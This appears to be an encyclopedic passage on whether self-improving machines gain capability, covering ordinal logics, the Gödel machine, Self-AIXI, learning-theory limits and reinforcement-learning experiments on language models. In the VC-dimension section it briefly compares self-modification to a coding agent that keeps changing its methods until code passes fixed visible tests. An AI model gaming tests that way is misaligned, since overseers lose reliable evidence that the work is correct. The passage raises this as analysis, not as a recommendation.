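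Turing partly solved this problem by allowing only carefully chosen notations. For example, one can write many ordinals as sums of powers of ω, such as ω²·3 + ω + 5, and compare them term by term, as one compares ordinary numbers digit by digit. The resulting order does not depend on any unsolved problem. Turing hoped to use such a system to measure the depth of theorems. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, he counted a theorem as deeper if its proof needed a larger ordinal. Logicians have since used natural notations to measure what PA and some stronger theories can prove.

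However, there is no generally accepted definition of a natural notation, and any particular system of notations stops at some ordinal. The sums of powers just described, with exponents that can themselves be such sums, cover every ordinal below ε₀. To go further, a machine needs a new system and a reason to believe that the system contains no endless descent. PA cannot prove this even for the notations below ε₀. The designer can build in the notations, or the machine can learn them from someone else or guess them. The machine can also work out a new system itself, but only as far as its existing axioms can prove that the system contains no endless descent.

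### Has the parent already accepted the stronger theory?

A defender of the objection can reply that Machine 0 had already implicitly accepted T₁, and Machine 1 only makes this explicit. This reply relies on what philosophers call the implicit commitment thesis, which says that someone who accepts the axioms and rules of T₀ should also accept that its theorems are true, and therefore that T₀ is consistent.

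*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives a version of the thesis from two principles. The first is that restating axioms in an equivalent form does not change what people are committed to. The second is that people who can see that their axioms include every instance of a general statement are also committed to the general statement. The argument can then go as follows for any property F of numbers.

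1. Take any string of symbols s and any number m. If s is a proof in T₀ that m has F, then T₀ proves that m has F. If it is not, T₀ can check that it is not. Either way, T₀ proves "if s is a proof that m has F, then m has F".
2. Adding all these statements to T₀ as axioms does not allow it to prove anything new. By the first principle, it does not change anyone's commitments.
3. The new axioms cover every s and every m. By the second principle, anyone who accepts T₀ is therefore committed to the general claim that if T₀ proves that a number has F, the number has F.

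This general claim is uniform reflection, which implies that T₀ is consistent. To see why, let F be a property no number can have, such as being different from itself. The argument works even for theories much weaker than PA.

One can satisfy either principle alone without any commitments beyond T₀, so a critic has to reject only one. The second is easier to dispute. Checking any particular string of symbols takes finitely many steps, but the general claim covers infinitely many strings. Someone might accept T₀ because they trust only reasoning about particular finite calculations. They could accept every instance of the general claim and still have no view about the claim itself. Insisting that they are committed to it anyway assumes what the thesis is supposed to show.

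The thesis also leaves open where commitment ends. If accepting T₀ commits someone to T₁, then accepting T₁ should commit them to T₂, and so on. Past the finite stages, the next step depends on a notation, and accepting T₀ does not commit anyone to the claim that program W is a notation. So even if the thesis is right, it does not follow that every later theory in such a series is implicit in the first.

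A simpler problem for machines is that an agent ought to accept its commitments but may never derive them. Machine 0 will never list "T₀ is consistent", even if anyone who accepts T₀ would be unreasonable to deny it. The thesis could still apply to a parent designed to reflect on its own axioms, and it seems most plausible for the people who design the machines. A mathematician who trusts PA can see, without Machine 1's help, that PA is consistent and that every theory in the finite series is sound. If that mathematician wrote both machines, Machine 1 surpasses Machine 0 but not its designer.

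### What the first program determines

The objector's best reply, which does not depend on what anyone accepts, is that if a line of machines receives nothing from outside, the first program determines every later machine. One can then use Machine 0's code alone to write a program that runs all the machines in turns. It gives Machine 0 one step, then Machines 0 and 1 two steps each, then Machines 0, 1 and 2 three steps each, and so on. It eventually lists every theorem that any machine in the line proves.

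Together, the machines in the line prove exactly the theorems of T_ω, so by Gödel's theorem none of them can prove that T_ω is consistent. A designer could add a better rule that goes past ω, but the same argument applies to the new line. As long as one program can generate all the machines, a single theory contains everything they prove, and if that theory is consistent, it leaves out some truths.

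However, the successor may still add to what Machine 0 can prove. Machine 0 could be altered to run Machine 5 and print its theorems, but it could just as easily print the theorems of an inconsistent theory. Without a reason to trust Machine 5, Machine 0 does not prove the theorems by printing them. So the objection holds if stored capacity includes everything a parent could print by running its descendants, but fails if it includes only what the parent can itself derive.

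### How little the description grows

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a version of this objection to self-improving minds that uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

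Suppose that program P₀ prints P₁, which prints P₂, and so on. Anyone can recover Pₙ from P₀ and the number n, by running P₀ until it prints its successor, running that successor until it prints the next one, and repeating this n times. The instructions for doing so have a fixed length, c. Writing the number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + c,

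apart from a much smaller term that marks where the number ends. For the millionth successor, log₂ n is about 20 bits, and for the billionth it is about 30. This holds even if each program completely rewrites its own code.

*contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* discusses the principle that a program cannot print another whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant. Applied to each generation separately, this principle would allow a million generations to add the constant a million times. The bound above is much tighter because one set of instructions covers all the generations.

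Matt Mahoney announced a model of a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", on a mailing list in September 2008. Yampolskiy (2015) reports Mahoney's proof that complexity in such a sequence of programs grows no faster than log n, and the interpretation that the programs gain very little knowledge. In the mailing-list thread, *A model of RSI*, a reader named Denis argued that a program only seems to rewrite itself. He gave the example of a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, by keeping a list of the moves still to make. The list changes as the program runs but the code does not, so someone who mistook the list for the program would think the program was changing.

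The bound is correct, but description length is a poor measure of what a machine can do. Machine 1,000,000's description is only about 20 bits longer than Machine 0's, yet it proves a million consistency statements that Machine 0 cannot, each stronger than the last. Conversely, adding a million random digits to a program that ignores them increases its description length by millions of bits without making it more capable.

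The measure also ignores how much work it takes to get from a description to the thing it describes. A short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it finds one of Fermat's last theorem. The proof it prints therefore has low complexity, although mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof and would not call it simple. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* turns to the length of proofs because a short description of a machine may just be a program that searches for it.

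Description length also doesn't measure speed, which a commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives as a reason to build a successor instead of simulating it.

The bound also applies only to closed lines. If each generation took in one unpredictable bit from outside and kept it, a million generations could add a million bits instead of about 20. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that a program's own processing cannot create information of this kind, but notes that a share of outside data that shrinks towards zero can still have an unlimited total effect. For example, if every generation learns from the same amount of data, and 1/n of the nth generation's data comes from outside, the total from outside grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

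## Rate of learning against stored capacity

A successor can reach its answers far sooner than its parent even if the two have the same axioms and the successor's description is only a few bits longer. The main reply to the objection is that this speed still has value, even though the parent could derive everything the successor derives if it had unlimited time.

### Finding one number in a million

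Suppose two learners each have to find a whole number, picked at random between 1 and 1,048,576, by asking questions of the form "is it at most x?" The first counts up from 1 and stops at the first yes, which takes about 524,000 questions on average. The second keeps halving the range, asking about 524,288 and then about the middle of whichever half contains the number. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, only one candidate remains after 20 questions. At one question a second, counting takes six days on average and halving takes 20 seconds.

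The counting learner can design the halving learner and prove that it works. Each answer leaves exactly half of the candidates, so 20 answers reduce them from 2²⁰ to 1. The counting learner can also prove that no method is guaranteed to finish in fewer, because 19 yes-or-no answers can turn out in only 2¹⁹ ways, too few to tell 2²⁰ numbers apart. It can complete both proofs before anyone has picked a number. So premise 2 of the objection, that the parent must know what its successor would conclude, fails here.

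The two learners have equal stored capacity. Both must ask questions to find the number, both can always find it with enough questions, and both can draw the same conclusions from the same answers. They differ in which questions they ask. The counting learner starts with "is it at most 1?", and the answer is almost certain to be no, so the question yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average. The halving learner asks questions that split the remaining candidates evenly, and each yields one bit. After 20 questions, the halving learner has found the number, while the counting learner has only about a 1 in 52,000 chance of having found it.

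A faster processor would be a poor substitute for the better method. Even at a thousand questions a second, the counting learner would take almost nine minutes on average. Doubling the range would double that time, but the halving learner would need only one more question.

### If the parent can run the method itself

Once the counting learner has written the halving method, it can use the method too. So the learner may have gained the capability by designing its successor, which would still have nothing its parent lacks. Whether this is right depends on when one compares the two.

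| Stage | What the parent holds | Questions it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before designing | The counting method | About 524,000 on average |
| After designing | Both methods | 20 |
| After the successor has run and reported | Both methods and the number | None |

The rejoinder compares the successor with the parent after the design work, but the original question is more naturally about the parent before it started. If designing the successor cut the parent's search from 524,000 questions to 20, the parent has improved itself, which is what the objection rules out. When an agent rewrites its own code, the parent running the new method is the successor.

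The parent's stored capacity has not changed, and in that sense it had the halving method all along, because it could have derived it. But deriving a method takes time. If the parent needs a whole day to think of halving, it still finishes about five days sooner on average than it would by counting. With only 16 numbers to choose from, counting takes 8.4 questions on average and halving takes 4, so the parent would have to find nearly 20,000 such numbers before the time saved made up for the day spent deriving the method.

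According to premise 3, an agent that knows what its successor would conclude can already reach those conclusions itself. In this example, the parent knows the conclusion only at the last stage, after the successor has done the work.

### When the parent cannot run its successor

Sometimes the parent cannot use its own design at all. In the simplest case, the successor receives data the parent never sees. If only the successor can talk to the person who picked the number, the parent knows that the search will take 20 questions but cannot carry it out.

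Better hardware is another case. A parent with one processor would need about a thousand days to repeat what a successor with a thousand similar processors does in a day. Extra memory can make an even greater difference, because the parent may not be able to make up for it by working longer. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an example in which a learner sees whole numbers labelled "yes" if they are at or above an unknown cut-off and "no" otherwise. An ordinary computer that can add memory as needed learns this easily. A machine with only 1,000 possible internal states can't learn every cut-off, because there are infinitely many. Examples that call for different cut-offs will sometimes leave it in the same state, and it will get at least one of those cut-offs wrong. The theorems about stored capacity avoid this problem by giving every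 machine unlimited paper.

The parent may also run out of time. In the usual mathematical model, an agent and its environment take turns, and each waits while the other computes, so the agent loses nothing however long it thinks. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, describes a model in which both run at once. The agent must produce an output in every cycle, and while it is still calculating, its latest output counts as its action.

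This distinguishes adaptability from self-improvement. An agent adapts when past observations lead it to a better action in the same situation, and it improves itself when internal changes lead it to the same action sooner. By this definition, an agent can improve itself without ever doing anything it could not eventually have done before.

In a preliminary simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 100,000 random agents for each of several sizes and ran every agent for 100 steps in each of 500 random environments. They rated each agent by how far it fell short of the best score in its worst environment. The best agents did better as the number of internal states rose, although each extra state helped less. None of these agents redesigned itself, so the simulation is evidence about larger machines, not about self-improvement.

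### Whether more resources add proof strength

A participant in an online discussion of Löb's theorem hoped that extra computing power might also let an agent use stronger proofs. Under this proposal, the agent could take any action it can prove good by assuming that a version of itself with unlimited resources is consistent. Another participant replied that consistency depends only on a theory's axioms and rules, and that the formal models already assume unlimited resources. The first participant answered that a limited machine working in an inconsistent theory may never reach a contradiction, but a larger machine may reach one.

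A faster successor can be less safe than its parent because it reaches any contradiction in their shared theory sooner. Suppose the theory is inconsistent, but the search for proofs reaches a contradiction only after 10¹⁵ steps. A parent that takes a million steps a second would need about 32 years to get there, and may well finish its work first. A successor a thousand times as fast would need less than 12 days, after which it could prove any action safe.

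### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that switches to a new method only after proving that the switch is worthwhile. The machine starts with a program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, the computing resources each operation uses, any known facts about its environment, and its goal.

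1. The proof searcher writes some candidate code to replace the current program.
2. It tries to prove that switching to this code now would bring more expected reward than continuing as before.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine switches. Otherwise, it keeps searching.

The machine must prove that switching now is better than "continuing as before," which includes looking for other replacements. It therefore cannot adopt a small change just because the change is an improvement.

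A Gödel machine that began by guessing a hidden number one value at a time could switch to halving the range of possible numbers if each question reduced its reward. To prove that the switch is worthwhile, it would need axioms stating that every number is equally likely and that the answers are truthful. If the person answering sometimes lies, the proof is still valid, but the new method can fail.

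In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, and its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes. Finishing in 50 hours instead of 100 doubles the reward. If the initial axioms are enough to decide the conjecture, a machine that lists their theorems will eventually find the answer, so self-improvement helps here only by saving time.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that the kind of consistent theory it uses can neither prove nor disprove some statements, so some good changes may be out of reach even with unlimited hardware. A more immediate problem is that the search for proofs uses up the time the machine is meant to save. If a task ends in an hour, a proof that takes two hours to find is useless for that task. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

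Löb's theorem may also be an obstacle. To approve the halving method, the machine needs to reason only about questions and answers. But the value of a new proof searcher depends on which later changes that searcher will approve. To approve the replacement, the machine would need some reason to expect those future proofs to be right, and it cannot prove in general that whatever its own theory proves is true.

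### Learning as stored computation

A successor can also be faster because it has kept the results of earlier work. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, uses this idea to compare learning with planning. An agent that only plans searches through possible futures before it acts, then discards the search and starts again after each new observation. An agent that learns stores the results of its computation in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and can reuse them.

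In a chess position with 30 legal moves at every turn, for example, looking five moves ahead means examining 30⁵, or about 24 million, positions. If the program has already searched four moves ahead from each of the 30 positions it could reach next, and has stored the results, it can get the same judgement from 30 look-ups. If it stores that judgement too, a later one-move search can be as good as a six-move search. The program could have done all of these searches from the start, so its stored capacity is unchanged, but it can now do much more in the next second.

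No program can store every chess position. A practical program has to generalise from the positions it has searched to similar ones, and it will sometimes do this badly and store mistakes along with the results of its search.

Catt and colleagues study the idea with two idealised agents, AIXI and Self-AIXI. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, usually giving more weight to simpler ones. It then searches all possible futures for the best action. No computer can run it. Self-AIXI has the same beliefs about its environment but predicts its own behaviour instead of searching.

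1. It uses the record of its past actions to predict how it will act from now on.
2. It estimates the reward that each available action would bring if it then behaved as predicted.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, which is at least as good as what it had predicted it would do.
4. It adds this action to its record, so that its next prediction takes account of the improvement.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap in performance between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero, given one assumption about how the gap behaves. Their argument shows that an agent which cannot gain much by changing its next action is already close to the best possible policy. If the expected gain from such a change is always below β, the expected shortfall is below

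β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

Here γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now, and α limits how much the expected shortfall can grow in one step, whichever action the agent takes. If β is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, the shortfall is below 0.01 when α is 0 and below about 0.018 when α is 0.05. When α is 0.12, γ(1 + α) is greater than 1 and the argument gives no limit. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to meet the condition except in unusual cases, but they have not proved it.

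Researchers also tested programs that approximate AIXI and Self-AIXI. The self-predicting program did better than the planning one in three environments and equally well in the other two. These tests are more relevant to speed than the theorem is, because no computer can run AIXI or Self-AIXI themselves. The theorem is more useful for showing where the gains end. Self-AIXI gradually catches up with AIXI but cannot do better on average, judged by the same beliefs, because AIXI by definition already makes the best use of them.

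### Can computation add information?

The data processing inequality seems to imply that an agent gains nothing by storing its own calculations. Let W be something unknown, X some data about it, and Y the result of a calculation on X. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

In the hidden-number example, 1,024 candidates remain after ten halving questions, and no calculation on the ten answers can narrow them down further. But the inequality applies only to answers the learner already has. The learner can still use calculation to choose a better next question and learn more from the answer.

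The inequality also ignores the time a calculation takes. To allow for it, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi and co-authors) considers an observer that can use any program able to predict some data X within a time limit T. Each program has a total cost in bits, which is the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. Let P* be the program with the lowest expected total,

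|P*| + E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The program's length, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, and measures the structure that this observer can learn. The other term, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A long string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either.

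Computation can greatly increase the entropy of data for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it expands a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so for that observer the string contains only 128 bits of information. To an observer with limited time, it looks like nearly a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that, if such generators exist, the entropy increases by nearly the difference in length between the key and the string. But the epiplexity stays close to zero, so the observer with limited time can learn almost nothing from the extra bits.

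Other calculations do create something to learn. In one experiment, a computer started with random rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated them 48 times. A cell's next state depended only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. This allows 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. A neural network then had to predict the final row from the first.

- With rule 15, the network soon made the best possible predictions, because the patterns were simple. There was little epiplexity or entropy.
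- With rule 30, it made no progress. The data had high entropy but no measurable epiplexity.
- With rule 54, it kept improving as training continued. The data had a mixture of entropy and epiplexity.

So three almost identical programs, run for the same number of steps, gave the network very different amounts to learn.

An observer may need a skill that nobody used to produce the data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader who wants to predict the ending has to reason from the clues. In a simple version of this, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. The network was given the sequences but only part of each table, and it learned to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence. The program always had the full table, so it contained no method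 for estimating the missing part.

An observer with more computing power can learn less structure. In another test with rule 54, networks with limited computing power did best by predicting the final row directly, and they seem to have learned recurring patterns and how these interact. Above a certain level of computing power, networks did better by working through the updates one step at a time. Epiplexity then fell sharply, probably because the networks needed little more than the basic rule.

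The order of the data also matters. Networks trained on chess games learned more structure when they saw the final position before the moves that led to it than when they saw the moves first. The networks that saw the final position first later became better at scoring positions, but no better at chess puzzles. A parent might therefore help a successor just by reordering the data it already has, although the extra structure may not be useful for a given task.

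### The cost of richer hypotheses

A successor that can learn more kinds of rule may also need more examples. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are equally likely, and the correct label is "yes" from 301 to 700 and "no" elsewhere. A parent that considers only rules of the form "yes from k upwards" will mislabel at least 30 per cent of the numbers, however many examples it sees. A successor that can also set an upper limit can learn the correct rule, but it must find two numbers instead of one. If a single cut-off had been enough, the parent would probably have needed fewer examples than the successor.

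The standard measure of this kind of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The family "yes from k upwards" has VC dimension 1, because it can label any one point either way but cannot label a lower point "yes" and a higher one "no". The family that labels numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d has VC dimension d + 1, because such a polynomial can change sign up to d times.

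A perfect fit to past examples is little evidence that a model will predict new ones well if its family of functions can fit any labels. Polynomials of degree nine, for example, can match any labels on any ten distinct points, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. If a successor uses one to fit ten examples, the fit alone gives it no reason to trust its prediction for an eleventh.

The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. To come within ε of the best rule in a family of dimension K, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs about

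(K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 95 per cent chance of success, this gives about 1,300 examples when K is 10 and about 10,300 when K is 100.

Wang and colleagues apply this to agents that change their own design. Their agents resemble short-sighted Gödel machines because they accept a change when they can prove that it immediately increases some measure of success on the evidence they have. An agent might raise the degree of its polynomials by one whenever this improves the measure. Each change can look sensible even as the agent becomes less able to learn from the available data.

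The paper's main theorem concerns the set of all rules that an agent could reach through changes it would accept. For any given accuracy and level of confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this whole set has finite VC dimension.

Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough. Suppose each version can use only one rule. Its family of rules then has VC dimension 0, since one rule cannot label a point both ways. But if every possible set of labels has a version that fits it, the agent can fit any set of labels by switching versions until it finds the right one. The paper compares this to a coding agent that keeps changing its tools and methods until its program passes a fixed set of visible tests.

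Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule, which sets two conditions for accepting a change. The new rules must belong to a family whose VC dimension is below a limit set in advance, and the change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a clear margin. For example, if the measured error is always within 1 percentage point of the true error, and the agent wants a real improvement of at least 1 point each time, it should require the measured error to fall by at least 3 points. If the measured error falls from 20 to 17 per cent, the true error was at least 19 per cent before and is at most 18 per cent now.

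This also limits the number of changes. An agent that starts with a true error of 30 per cent, in a family whose best rule has an error of 10 per cent, can make at most 20 improvements of 1 percentage point each. To improve further, it needs a richer family and enough data to justify using it. The agent must also leave the two conditions unchanged, or at least change them only in ways that preserve the limit, because otherwise it might accept a change that weakens them.

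The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, and its guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable source. Real data are usually easier to learn from than this worst case. Large neural networks often predict well even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn in practice. The paper's result that agents will keep enlarging their families indefinitely also assumes that they are directly rewarded for doing so. Without that reward, whether they lose the guarantee depends on which changes they accept.

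The theorem is still useful for separating how long a learner takes from how many examples it needs. Wang and colleagues also show that moving a learner to another general-purpose computer changes only the time. A line of successors with a fixed set of examples can therefore keep getting faster, but it cannot keep enlarging its family of rules under this guarantee. If it can label new examples correctly by itself, as it can when the examples are finished games, it can use computing time to produce more data, which gives it more room to enlarge the family.

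## Experiments on models trained on their own output

Researchers can use large language models to test whether a machine can gain anything from its own work. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token, a word or part of a word, from probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. They can then train the base model further on text it wrote itself. In terms of self-improvement, the base model is the parent and the retrained model is the successor.

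The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths problem several times, and a program compares its final answers with an answer key. For a programming problem, the program runs tests on the model's code instead. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. The model isn't shown how to solve the problems, but people still have to supply the problems and the answers.

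*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of such training. It might make a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally, or it might extend what the model can do at all. According to the paper, the type of training doesn't determine which effect occurs. A model that imitates good enough demonstrations can pick up behaviour it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify old behaviour.

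### The chance of success in k attempts

Researchers often test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 2 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent. After training, it solves A on 50 per cent of attempts but no longer solves B.

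| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 50% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 25% | 95.9% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer. The base model overtakes it at 48 attempts and is better for someone who can collect 256 answers and recognise a correct one.

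Pass@256 has to be calculated for each problem before the results are averaged. Putting the trained model's average success rate of 25 per cent into the formula would give a pass@256 of nearly 100 per cent and hide the fact that the model can no longer solve problem B.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 per cent.

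### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The maths problems ranged from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested programming and problems with images. They gave the models up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME.

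The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a smaller base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach it new ones.

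The trained model's solutions also resembled what the base model tends to write, judging by the probability the base model assigned to them. This supports the same conclusion, but the check covered only two problems.

The evidence that training removes abilities the base model had is weaker. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the base model's pass@256 on unseen competition problems was 69.1 per cent, and the trained models scored between 67.0 and 69.7. On an easier benchmark, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. The loss was clearer after longer training with one of the algorithms. Between steps 150 and 450, that model's pass@1 on the unseen problems rose from 25.1 to 28.3 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9.

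The training method helps to explain such losses. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares it with the group's average r̄ and spread σ:

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ.

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the hardest problems, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

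For problem B in the example, 92 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success. Problem A starts only slightly better, at 85 per cent, but each improvement on A puts more successes into later groups. Changes that help with A can also alter how the model approaches B. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses are concentrated on problems like B, which the base model rarely solves. Zhou proposes training hard only on problems where the base model has succeeded often enough, and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. In three training runs, this beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and the number of problems solved with many attempts.

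Yue and colleagues did find one method, distillation, that produced a model that beat its base model at both small and large k. But the distilled model learned from solutions that a stronger model wrote, so it gained from outside information.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Its pass@256 would be 23 per cent and its pass@1,024 would be 64 per cent.

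To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Among the school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same crossing curves in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the base models' success, though the AIME sample is tiny.

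*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. A second language model judges the reasoning, since reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested several such judges by inserting errors into solutions, and they accepted the damaged reasoning almost as often as the undamaged reasoning. The judge from the original study even accepted most wrong answers. CoT-Pass@k made a difference for the older base model in the original study, but it added almost nothing to pass@k for current models.

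Another option is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that larger numbers reward guessing and blur the differences between models. But 32 attempts would solve problem B only 27.5 per cent of the time, so a small k also hides much of what a base model can do.

Even when the reasoning is sound, pass@k is an awkward measure of stored capacity. If a model gives every token at least a tiny probability, it will eventually print every correct solution. So will a program that picks tokens at random, even though it has no mathematical knowledge. Knowing the answer also requires picking it out from the wrong ones. The experimenter does this with an answer key, so pass@k measures the model together with a perfect checker. Machine 0 in the series of theorem provers had a similar limitation,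 because it could print a stronger machine's theorems without any justification for them.

If a base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, that is good evidence that training didn't create the ability, because a modest search was enough to find a solution. Failure on all 256 attempts is only weak evidence that training did create it, since a model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

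### Evidence for new abilities

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can work out. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training did the same. This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' experiment, in which pass@256 fell, but they trained for only a few hundred steps and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

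Other evidence comes from tasks that combine skills. In the game Countdown, a player has to make a target from given numbers, such as 16 from 3, 5 and 2 as (3 + 5) × 2. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each solution as a tree, in which 3 + 5 is one branch. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build trees of shapes they had not met in training. They learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. The models seem to have reused familiar steps in new arrangements.

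*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the same model trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 per cent.

Other experiments found that models don't learn to combine skills so easily:

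- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate maths skills, but they usually failed when a problem needed two together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, they made no progress, even though they could solve each part.
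- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills did less for the combined tasks.

A model that learns to combine skills it already has may not have gained any stored capacity. Fodor made the same point about concepts. But a model that never combines its skills gets little use from them.

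### Attempts to settle the dispute

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggested one reason for the conflicting results. In a controlled setting, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but not out of reach. Experiments with problems that are too easy or too hard would therefore show no new ability.

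*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on how often the base model produces complete solutions and whether it has the separate skills that a solution needs. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them common. If it has the skills but hardly ever combines them, there is almost nothing to reward. If it lacks a skill, it has to acquire that skill first. In artificial tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already succeeded occasionally. Given some examples of how to combine skills, other models began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then greatly improved them too. This would explain why the models in *Select and Improve* needed their two-part examples.

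The experiment by Cai and colleagues fits this account. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. They chose ten of each, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those twenty, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A small amount of outside help made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show what a model could do by itself.

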